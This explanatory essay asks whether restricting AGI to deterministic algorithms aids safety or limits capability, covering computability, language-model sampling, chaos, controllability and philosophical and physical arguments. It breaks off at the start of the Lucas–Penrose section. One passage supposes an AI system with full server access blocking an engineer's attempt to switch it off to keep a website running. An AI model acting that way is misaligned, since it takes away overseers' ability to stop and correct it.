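# Whether restricting AGI to deterministic algorithms makes it safer or less capable

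## What it means to restrict an AI system to determinism and algorithms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. Some researchers would build AGI, or at least its safety-critical parts, only from deterministic algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures that always give the same output from the same starting point. They expect such a system to be easier to predict and control. Critics reply that the world is uncertain, open-ended and perhaps fundamentally random, so a system restricted in this way may be unable to model it properly.

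People on both sides of the debate use "deterministic" to mean several different restrictions, and an argument for or against one may not apply to the others.

### Algorithms, computability and chance

An algorithm is a finite procedure that a machine can carry out mechanically, such as long division or sorting a list of names. To make this idea precise enough for proofs, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device in 1936, now called the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as having an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol the machine can meet, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. For example, two states are enough to write 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. In state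 A, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state B. In state B, it writes 1, moves right and returns to state A.

A function is computable if some Turing machine can work it out, given enough time and memory. Some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Other functions are not computable at all. For example, Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a particular symbol. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can solve any problem an algorithm can solve. If they are right, a faster computer can solve problems sooner but can't solve any that are beyond a Turing machine.

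A system is deterministic if the same input and the same starting state always give the same output. Turing's machine meets this condition because its state and the symbol under the head determine the next step. Turing also described "choice machines", which wait at certain points for an outside operator to decide. The outputs of a stochastic system follow a probability distribution and can differ between runs, like throws of a die. Pseudo-random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, which computes them from a starting number called the seed. They look random to someone who doesn't have the seed, but anyone who has it can reproduce the whole sequence.

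Writers disagree about whether a procedure that makes random choices is still an algorithm. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, describes an algorithmic procedure as "mechanical, stepwise, deterministic", while the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defines an AI as an algorithm that may be "deterministic or probabilistic". The stricter definition is clearer here, and under it a program that makes random choices is an algorithm with a source of random bits attached.

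### Four different restrictions

The phrase "only deterministic algorithms" can stand for any of these rules:

- the algorithmic restriction: the system may do only what an algorithm can do;
- the deterministic restriction: the system may not choose its outputs at random;
- the reproducibility restriction: repeated runs must give outputs identical to the last bit;
- the fixed-rule restriction: behaviour must follow rules that people wrote in advance, not functions that the system learned from data.

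A system can be deterministic without being algorithmic. A hypothetical box that correctly answered Turing's question about printing for every possible machine would always give the same answer to the same question, yet no algorithm could produce all its answers. AI theory has a related example in AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward. Armstrong describes it as the best such agent in theory, and as incomputable, though computable approximations exist.

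Whether an algorithmic system is deterministic can depend on what counts as its input. Suppose a music player shuffles songs using a seed taken from the clock. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, so the player is algorithmic, but a listener who presses the shuffle button twice hears two different orders. The player is deterministic if the seed counts as part of its input, but not if the button press is the only input.

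Reproducibility requires more than avoiding random choices. Computers round most decimal fractions, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the machine adds first. A program that splits a long sum among several processors, and adds the partial results in whatever order they arrive, can therefore give different final digits from one run to the next, even though it makes no random choices. The output of hosted language models can also vary, even at supposedly deterministic settings, and *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites several attempts to prevent this.

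The fixed-rule restriction concerns where a system's behaviour comes from. A programmer might write a player of rock-paper-scissors with the instruction "throw a die; on 1 or 2 play rock, on 3 or 4 paper, on 5 or 6 scissors". Its moves are random even though people wrote every rule. By contrast, a spam filter that learned from a million e-mails and no longer updates classifies the same message the same way every time, but nobody wrote the rule it applies. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, makes a similar distinction between symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicitly defined rules, and subsymbolic AI, which encodes information implicitly and can learn that encoding from raw data.

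*Phionyx* (2026), which proposes a deterministic software layer to govern language models, describes earlier work on "deterministic AI" as rule-based systems, symbolic reasoning and constraint satisfaction, and contrasts these with the creative abilities of probabilistic models. This contrast leaves out systems that are both deterministic and learned, such as the frozen spam filter.

### A deterministic program in an uncertain world

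Determinism in a program is also different from determinism in the world, and a program can be deterministic whether or not the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a deterministic world as one where, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes everything that happens afterwards. Whether the actual world is like that is an open question in physics and philosophy.

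A system's world model is the part that represents how its surroundings behave, and a deterministic system can have a world model full of probabilities. For example, a weather program might always output "30% chance of rain" when it receives a certain set of pressure and humidity readings. The program is deterministic even if the weather is not. Its output is a statement about chance, which forecasters can check by counting whether rain falls on about three in ten of the days that get this forecast. A stochastic program can also estimate a fixed number, such as when it estimates π by scattering random points over a square and counting how many land inside a circle.

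A ban on random outputs is therefore not a ban on representing chance. What the system may not do is act by drawing lots.

### Where the randomness in a language model comes from

Language models are the most familiar case of AI that people call "probabilistic", and they are already algorithms. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for a GPT-type model, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program looks up a list of numbers for each token, adds numbers that encode its position, and passes the result through layers of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. The last step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. None of these steps involves chance, and on digital hardware each operation is finite arithmetic,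 which a Turing machine could do with enough tape and time.

The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling and the only one in generating text that involves chance. It appends the token to the text and runs the whole calculation again. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls the draw. The program raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0.1 the leading token has about 99.9%. In the limit of temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

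Even the draw is usually pseudo-random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a common method, in which a generator takes a seed and a counter and returns a number. The three candidates above divide the range from 0 to 1, with the first covering 0 to 0.6, the second 0.6 to 0.9 and the third the rest. If the generator returns 0.72, the system picks the second token. It will pick the same token every time it runs with the same probabilities and seed.

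In practice, training also involves randomness, such as when engineers shuffle the data, but the model's parameters do not change once training ends. An ordinary language model therefore already satisfies the algorithmic restriction, and greedy decoding removes the random choice of tokens. The fixed-rule restriction would exclude the model because nobody wrote down its behaviour in advance.

### Deterministic, predictable, controllable

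A system is predictable if an observer can tell, with acceptable effort, what it will do before it does it. Determinism does not guarantee this. The standard illustration is a simple rule that involves no chance: take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1−*x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, then about 0.0225.

Suppose an observer knows the starting number only to one part in ten billion. Each step multiplies a small error by |4−8*x*|, which ranges from 0 to 4 depending on *x*. Over many steps, the error doubles on average with each step, which Hypertextbook's *Measuring Chaos* expresses as a Lyapunov exponent (the average rate at which nearby starting points separate) of 1 in base 2. The error grows to about one part in ten million after 10 steps, one in ten thousand after 20, and a tenth after 30. After 33 steps it is nearly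 as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is worthless. Knowing the starting number ten billion times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 steps.

Rounding alone has the same effect. The rule has an exact formula, sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √*x*₀), for the value after *n* steps. Cook (2013), in *exact chaos*, computed the sequence from the same starting number in two ways, by applying the rule repeatedly and by using the formula. The results agreed at 40 steps, began to differ at 45 and were almost unrelated by 55. Ordinary computer numbers carry roughly 50 bits of precision, and each step loses about one. The biologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, had already warned scientists that simple deterministic equations can produce "apparently random fluctuations".

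If a calculation takes no further input once it starts, an observer who has the exact program and starting number can run a copy and read off the answer. This is less useful for an AI system that takes input from cameras, users and websites, because nobody has the exact input in advance. Theorems also limit what anyone can establish about programs in general without running them.

A process can also be predictable without being deterministic. Nobody can reliably predict a single toss of a fair coin, but a million tosses will almost certainly give between 49.8% and 50.2% heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for humans and other finite observers, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out, in a paper republished by HackerNoon,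 that the developers of the chess machine Deep Blue could foresee that it would play to win, but not which move it would make on a given turn.

A system is controllable if people can direct, correct or stop it, whether or not they can predict what it will do. Under ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a controllable system must be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A firework rocket is fairly predictable, but nobody can call it back once the fuse has burned down. Someone listening to a music player on shuffle can always press stop, even though they cannot guess the next song. The specification adds that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques do not allow full explanation or verification, that is, systems people cannot fully predict.

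### The case for the restrictions and the case against them

Supporters argue that restricted systems are easier to predict, test and correct. A deterministic system that passes a test will pass it again under exactly the same conditions. A stochastic system that fails once in a thousand draws will pass a single test 99.9% of the time, leaving the fault undetected. Engineers can also replay a deterministic system's failure exactly to find its cause and confirm that the repair worked. If people wrote the rules, a reviewer can read them before anyone switches the system on. Yampolskiy, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the control of deterministic systems "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem" than that of non-deterministic ones.

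Critics argue that rules written in advance cover only the situations people thought of, and some philosophers hold that no algorithm could cope with a world that keeps producing new ones. Others argue that physics includes events without determining causes and that logic includes quantities no algorithm can compute. People who work with language models raise a more practical objection. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat these models as deterministic programs, arguing that a single fixed answer hides abilities and dangers that appear only across many samples. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) describes randomness as a source of creativity and varied solutions, and proposes leaving the model unrestricted inside a deterministic layer that enforces the safety rules.

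## Philosophical arguments that no algorithm can cope with an open world

Some philosophers and biologists hold that the world keeps producing situations nobody could have described in advance, and that a machine running an algorithm cannot deal with them. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) uses this idea to argue that no system equivalent to a Turing machine can be an AGI.

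These critics object to restricting AGI to algorithms of any kind. In their view, programs that work with probabilities face the same limit as deterministic ones, so letting an AI system make random choices would not help. If they are right, engineers will have to build AGI from something other than ordinary computers. The critics suggest living cells as one possibility.

### New uses for old objects

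The argument starts from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an agent's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. An affordance depends on the agent as well as the object, since a staircase that lets one person get upstairs is an obstacle to someone in a wheelchair.

Roli and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new affordances.
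2. Nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have.
3. An algorithm works only with the categories and rules it starts with (its "ontology") and with whatever follows from them.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a use that was not already in its ontology, at least implicitly.
5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

To support the first step, they define general intelligence broadly, to include reasoning, learning, common sense, coping with ambiguity and setting one's own goals. Their example is a person who plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag, held in place with duct tape. Corks and rags aren't made for this purpose, and the person has no plan to follow.

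The second step of the argument concerns the uses of objects. A screwdriver can also open a paint can, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. These uses don't follow from one another. Someone who knows that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper can't deduce from this that its corners will split a shell. The paper calls the number of uses "indefinite" rather than infinite, because nobody knows how many there are or has a rule for generating them.

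The third step is about programs. A planning program can work out that an engine block will open a coconut only if its database contains the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that breakable things break when they strike hard, sharp corners. Roli and colleagues compare such a program to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, all fixed by the shape of the bricks. A child who also has sticky tape and a knife can make things that are not among those combinations.

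They think learning programs have the same limitation. An observer who has seen many black ravens can conclude that all ravens are black only if the observer already has the categories "raven" and "black". Similarly, a program that keeps revising its estimate of how well engine blocks work as paperweights will never discover that they can also crack open coconuts.

Another argument is that programs have no motives of their own. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so things can be good or bad for it. Nothing matters in this way to a program, which takes its goals from people. On this view, a program has no basis of its own for treating one feature of an engine block as more relevant than another.

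### The objections they anticipate

Roli and colleagues extend the argument to robots, even though a robot can bump into things its programmers never thought of. They imagine one that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it may hit the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it has no way to tell that this discovery is progress and that pushing the block to the left is not. If the solution takes several steps and only the last brings visible success, the robot depends on luck.

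Another objection to these arguments is that deep learning finds patterns nobody told it to look for. Proponents reply that designers still choose the data and the measure of success, so the categories are implicit in those choices. They also don't count a program's ability to surprise people as evidence against their view, because a chess program's move may astonish its opponent and still follow from the rules by calculation.

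They rule out AGI only for systems based on Turing machines, so they are more open to the possibility of future technology. But they warn that the alternative, an AGI that really chose its own goals, might not share human interests, and people might be unable to control it.

The objection they call "quite serious" is that nobody may be able to tell a good enough imitation of agency from the real thing. They answer that their account explains more about living things, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That gives biologists a reason to prefer it, but an imitation that did everything a real agent does would be just as capable and dangerous.

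### Why a program does not need the list

The weak point is the inference from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find a new one". A search program needs only a way to generate attempts and a way to recognise success, not a list of answers.

Suppose a robot arm has six joints and can set each to 100 angles. It can take up a trillion poses, and there are 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of ten poses. That number is enormous but finite, and a short program could step through the sequences one at a time. If the arm can crack a coconut on an engine block in ten moves, one of these sequences does it. The program needs a camera and a way to recognise a broken shell, but it does not need the concept of a sharp corner. A program can therefore list the arm's movements easily, even though "uses" may be impossible to list because people can describe the same movement in endless ways.

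Trying 10¹²⁰ sequences is hopeless in practice, so Roli and colleagues are right to ask how long the robot would take. But a long search time does not show that a Turing machine cannot do the task, and learning can shorten the search. For example, a robot that has already broken nuts on stones might try other heavy objects with hard edges first.

The authors could reply that, in that case, the engine block was implicitly in the robot's ontology. But if "implicitly" covers everything a program might learn from whatever its sensors detect in the future, the fourth step no longer excludes much. If it covers only categories that the designers had in mind, the step is false of ordinary learning systems. A spam filter, for example, can come to rely on combinations of words that none of its designers noticed.

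Missing something is also different from lacking general intelligence. Perhaps every program would overlook some use of a screwdriver, but so does every person. To show that AGI is impossible, Roli and colleagues would have to identify uses that people find and programs can't. Turing's proof about printing is somewhat similar, because it shows that any program proposed for the job must fail. Roli and colleagues offer no comparable proof about screwdrivers.

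They appeal to the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that a living system "has no largest model", so any formal description of it leaves something out. But they accept that scientists can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed. A learning program extends its own model in much the same way. They also cite other researchers who expressed Rosen's diagram of a living system as a computer program.

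Their best empirical evidence comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers let simulated organisms reproduce, mutate and compete. They report that some organisms in a simulation called Avida became parasites, but that such simulations tend to stall at some level of complexity. A simulated creature can only eat what the programmer has made edible. This is good evidence that a closed simulation runs out of novelty, but weaker evidence about a robot in a kitchen, whose surroundings contain far more than its programmer put there.

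The paper also drew a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI. The person who posted *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"* had read only the abstract and asked what they were missing, since AI systems learn for themselves and are known for reaching their goals in unexpected ways. Another user responded to the paper's claim that an algorithmic system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and not on the history of its internal organisation. The user pointed out that a language model has plenty of such history in the parameters it learned during training, and more in the text it is currently working on. This is a fair answer if "history" means memory. Roli and colleagues mean something narrower, the history of a body that maintains itself, but they don't show that finding a new use for an engine block requires such a history.

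### Large worlds and small worlds

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives a later version of the argument that relies less on lists of uses. It uses the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. In a "small world", every problem is well defined. In chess, for example, the rules fix the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as winning. In a "large world", information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and most problems are not well defined. Someone wondering whether to change careers has no fixed list of options and no agreed test of success.

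Before anyone can solve a problem of this sort, they have to work out which features of the situation matter. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization and attribute it to every organism, down to bacteria. What is relevant depends on the organism. A paramecium, which is a single cell, has to drill through water that is like syrup at its scale, while a porpoise barely notices the stickiness and has to deal with how the water flows.

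One argument is that no algorithm can fully cope with an open world, because trying to do so leads to an infinite regress. To solve a problem, an algorithm needs a defined set of possibilities to search. Choosing that set is another problem, which needs its own set, and so on. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because something must first recognise which rule suits the situation.

The regress stops, however, if some process supplies a starting point without having to choose it from a wider set. Evolution does this for bacteria. Those that happened to swim towards sugar left more descendants, which inherited the tendency. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that the successes and failures of earlier generations can shape what an organism treats as good or bad. Training does something similar for a neural network. Engineers choose the data and the measure of success, but they do not write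 down which features are relevant. When asked whether a tenant may keep a dog, a language model can find the right clause in a long lease, although nobody gave it a list of relevant clauses.

Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the lease does not matter to the model, whereas sugar matters to a bacterium, which will die without food. That may be true, but here "relevant" means important to whoever has the goal, rather than useful for reaching it. A program can pick out what is useful for reaching a goal even if nothing matters to it.

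They also concede that a program can partly imitate relevance realization. They claim only that it can never capture all of it, and an AGI may not need to. The regress argument does not settle the mathematical question of how well a learner can do when the true world lies outside its hypothesis class.

### Whether AGI requires a model of the brain

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a separate argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They contend that AGI is mathematically impossible and so will never be built. In outline, they argue that engineers could build an AGI only by writing software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can build such models for complex systems. They compare AGI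 to a perpetual motion machine and think that even the general intelligence of a crow is out of reach.

They call a system complex if it has features that make the usual mathematical methods fail. For example, its behaviour may depend on much more than its last few steps, as when a remark in conversation refers to a quarrel from ten years ago. Averages over time may also be a poor guide to what it will do next. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simplest cases. They believe both probabilistic and deterministic models fail on such systems, so their argument, like Roli and colleagues', gives no special reason to prefer a stochastic AI to a deterministic one.

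The computer scientist William Rapaport disputes almost every step of this argument. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that AGI has to function as well as a human mind but does not have to copy the brain. In Rapaport's terms, one program simulates another if it produces the same outputs by any method, and emulates it only if it also follows the same procedure. Two programs that sort the same list of names by different methods simulate each other but do not emulate each other. Simulation would be enough for AGI. It would not have to match a particular person, since people vary and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

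Rapaport also separates two meanings of the claim that complex systems "cannot" be modelled. It may mean that nobody currently knows how to model them, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the first. They cite Turing's work as an example of a mathematical impossibility, but they give no such proof themselves and rely partly on the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

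Finally, Rapaport points out that people also get by with incomplete models of the world. A self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a mathematical guarantee that it will never crash.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say that mathematical models cannot capture the irregular behaviour of complex systems accurately enough to be useful to an engineer, and that such behaviour occurs throughout the brain, even in the turbulent flow of blood that supplies the neurons.

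Even so, predicting a system is different from building something that behaves like it. Someone who knows the starting number only approximately cannot forecast the values produced by the chaotic rule 4*x*(1−*x*) for long. But a program that applies the rule to a slightly different number will produce a sequence whose values jump about in the same way and fall in each part of the range about as often. Similarly, an AGI would have to hold a conversation as people do, without having to predict what a given person will say next.

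Part of the argument can now be checked against language models. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) applies the book's arguments to large language models. But *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which also denies that computation alone can fully replicate human intelligence, accepts that in many practical settings these models' output is indistinguishable from that of competent people. Engineers achieved this without a predictive model of the brain, so building a machine that converses does not require emulating the brain.

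### Mathematical insight and the results of 2026

Roli and colleagues argue that even mathematics, a highly rule-bound activity, depends on more than rules. They cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem and described doing mathematics as stumbling around a dark room, bumping into the furniture, until he found the light switch and could move on to the next dark room. Roli and colleagues regard finding the switch as an insight, which is neither deduction nor induction, and write that "the insight itself is not algorithmic". The physicist Roger Penrose holds a similar view, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

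In 2022 this was hard to test, because no AI system was solving famous open problems in mathematics. But in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Erdős thought that, as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Four points at the corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond whose short diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Mathematicians had worked on the question for 80 years, and nine from outside the company verified the disproof.

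This success was not isolated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that computers are simply good at searching for counterexamples, which would take more patience than insight.

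These systems run on digital computers, so their calculations are algorithmic. Roli and colleagues can't attribute the results to any random draws the systems make, because they hold that probability doesn't lift the limit on algorithms. So if the claim is that an algorithm cannot reach results that would take a mathematician real insight, it is false.

Jaeger had partly anticipated this in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which lists long mathematical proofs, along with chess and Go, among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms can beat people. But if mathematics belongs to the small world, Wiles's dark rooms are no longer an example of something that algorithms can't do.

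One could still say that the machine produced the proof without having the insight, because it did not understand what it was doing. The results of 2026 can't refute this claim, which is about meaning and experience rather than performance. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues similarly, accepting that machines may match what people do but denying that they therefore share people's experience. The results also don't affect the claim about intrinsic goals. It was Erdős who found the unit distance problem interesting, and nothing in the disproof suggests that the model cared about the answer.

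Mathematics is also a favourable case for a machine, because the question is precise and experts can check the answer. A program that settles an 80-year-old conjecture might still be poor at mending a ceiling with whatever is in the cupboard. But engineers would have to measure the size of that gap, and the philosophical argument gives no reason to expect it to last.

### Intrinsic goals and the case for concentrating on narrow AI

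Jaeger uses the claim about goals to argue that debates about AI should concentrate on narrow AI, meaning tools built for particular tasks, because true AGI is "extremely unlikely" with present methods. Jaeger worries about deceptive uses of these tools and their effects on human behaviour, and calls regulation "urgent and indispensable". Roli and colleagues also consider fears of AGI "greatly exaggerated", because they think no machine of the present kind will want to replace anyone. They expect more harm from Facebook than from Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

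Jaeger has since kept the argument but stated more clearly what it leaves open. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger agrees that current AI shows "plenty of intelligent behavior" if intelligence means solving problems. But Jaeger thinks it lacks judgement about which problems are worth solving, because nothing is good or bad for a machine that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. Jaeger does not rule out that someone may one day build a device with judgement, but thinks its design would have to be radically different from today's computers. The interview also covers Jaeger's paper *The Cyborg Myth*, which argues that engineers could not replace a brain with artificial parts one neuron at a time, because nobody can write a complete list of what a neuron does. This argument has the same gap as the one about screwdrivers, since an incomplete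 list might still cover everything that thinking requires.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how AGI is defined. Jaeger may be right that no algorithm qualifies if AGI must set its own goals and find things meaningful. But if AGI only has to be good at intellectual tasks, it does not need intrinsic goals, because people can give it goals. Jaeger also counts large language models as narrow AI, which stretches the meaning of "narrow", since the same model can translate a letter, write a program and attempt a proof.

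The policy advice depends on the definition too. A machine can be hard to control even if it has no desires of its own. Suppose a company instructs an AI system to keep a website online at all times and gives it full access to the servers. The system might block an engineer's attempt to switch it off, because the website would then go down. It would be pursuing the company's goal, but that would not make it easier to stop. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that systems without wants can still do harm, and they support rules for AI for this reason. But rules written only for narrow tools could miss the danger of a system that resists being switched off.

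On the other hand, Jaeger and colleagues hold that a system confined to algorithms can never acquire goals of its own, and Roli and colleagues warn that an AGI free of that limit might be beyond human control. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to keep AI algorithmic. Jaeger and colleagues seldom mention this benefit, and the restriction would not make the goals that people give AI any safer.

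## Arguments from physics and logic that the world is not deterministic or not computable

Other critics of deterministic AI appeal to physics and logic. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, so some people conclude that a deterministic machine cannot match the world. Others conclude from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof, that human minds, or even the universe, do things no algorithm can do. A few writers want to build randomness into AI systems to make them safer or more lifelike.

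### What Bell tests rule out

Quantum mechanics predicts the chance that a radium atom will decay within a year, but not which atoms will decay. Einstein suspected that the theory omits something, such as a hidden property that determines when each atom decays.

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of theories of this kind. The test resembles a game for two boxes that are far apart. In each round, each box receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and outputs +1 or −1. The boxes win if their outputs match, unless both bits are 1, in which case they win if their outputs differ. They cannot communicate during a round, but they can carry instructions prepared in advance.

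If both boxes always answer +1, they win for three of the four possible pairs of bits. No instructions can do better, because answers that match for the first three pairs must also match for the fourth, so the boxes can win at most 75% of the time on average. Tossing coins does not help, since it only selects between sets of instructions at random. But if the boxes measure entangled particles, which share a single quantum state, quantum mechanics predicts that they can win about 85% of the time. Physicists usually report the result as a number *S*, which is 2 for a 75% win rate and about 2.83 for 85%.

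*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) describes playing this game with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 km apart. Each side chose its measurement and recorded the answer within 4.27 microseconds, the time light takes to cover that distance, so no signal travelling at the speed of light could carry one box's question to the other in time. A third station signalled when the electrons were ready, so the researchers could count every round that followed. In 220 hours they completed 245 rounds and found *S* = 2.42, equivalent to winning about 80% of the time. They calculated a 3.9% probability that boxes obeying the limit would do at least this well by luck. That is modest evidence on its own, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem* (2004) describes decades of experiments that nearly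 all agree with quantum mechanics, including others in 2015 that closed the same loopholes.

These experiments rule out local explanations, in which each particle's behaviour depends only on its own properties and immediate surroundings, but they don't rule out determinism. The 75% limit applies whether the boxes toss coins or follow fixed instructions, and *What Bell Did* (2014) concludes that no local theory, deterministic or not, can reproduce the quantum results.

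### Deterministic versions of quantum mechanics

At least two well-developed versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic. In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. The starting positions fix everything that happens later, and results look random because nobody can measure those positions precisely enough to predict them. The theory exceeds Bell's limit because a measurement in one place can affect a distant particle. In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state of the universe develops deterministically and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of it, but an observer in one branch sees only one result. The Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks follow, treats measurement results as random.

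The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls quantum mechanics "one of the best prospects for a genuinely deterministic theory in modern times". It also reports a serious gap in Bohm's version, which does not yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories that physicists use for elementary particles. Bell tried to extend Bohm's version to quantum field theory, but the resulting theory was random.

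Physicists disagree about which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 respondents, reprinted in Scientific American as *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36% favoured Copenhagen, 15% many-worlds and 7% Bohmian mechanics. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct, rather than adequate or useful.

An experiment the same year seemed to count against Bohmian mechanics. Physicists measured light in a region that, by classical rules, it lacked the energy to enter. They inferred speeds of around 1,000 km per second and argued that Bohmian particles there should stand still. Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, reply that the particles stand still only in an idealised calculation with a perfectly steady wave. A real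 pulse contains a spread of energies and leaks through the mirrors, and both effects set the particles moving. The experimenters inferred the speed from the share of light in each of two channels, and Bohmian mechanics predicts the same shares as the standard theory. They maintain their position in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025), but it is hard to see how the measurement can refute Bohmian mechanics when both theories predict the same result.

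This dispute matters little for an AI system, because the best available forecast of a radium atom's decay is the same probability whichever version is right, and a deterministic program can calculate it.

### Random does not mean uncomputable

Half of any sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years, so each atom has about a 0.043% chance of decaying in the next year. Decay may be truly random, but this probability is easy to calculate. A process can also be deterministic but uncomputable, like an imaginary box that correctly answers whether any given program will ever print a particular symbol, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

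Randomness is uncomputable in one narrow sense. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, it is practically certain that no program could print the exact sequence of results, because there are far more infinite sequences than programs. But people could not predict the sequence either, and a simulation of coin-tossing only needs to produce sequences with the same statistics.

The physical Church–Turing thesis, the version that bears on AI, holds that a computer can simulate any physical process. It differs from the ordinary Church–Turing thesis, which is about what anyone can work out by following a procedure. The ordinary thesis could be true even if some physical object did things that no procedure could reproduce. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of the physical thesis as the real foundation of the ordinary one. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum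 Mechanics* argues that this confuses a question of mathematics with a question about nature.

Under Deutsch's version of the thesis, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that needs only finite resources. As *Simulation Quantization* (2014) explains, "perfectly" means that the computer's outputs follow the same probabilities as the system's, although its inner workings may differ. Random physics therefore does not violate the thesis. A computer would need a source of random bits to imitate a random system, but not to calculate the probabilities.

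Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind. An ordinary computer can calculate the same probabilities to any desired accuracy, though it may take far longer. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson considers speculative ideas about quantum gravity, the unfinished theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity. If they are right, an ordinary computer could simulate the observable universe in roughly 2 to the power of 10¹²² steps. Nobody will ever run a program that long, but because the number of steps is finite, the universe would still be computable.

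The physical thesis is an unproven hypothesis about nature. A single process that no Turing machine could imitate would refute it. *Hypercomputation* points out that nature could contain such processes without anyone being able to use them, so refuting the thesis might not help engineers.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argue that human mathematicians are a counterexample. They rely on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a machine to check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

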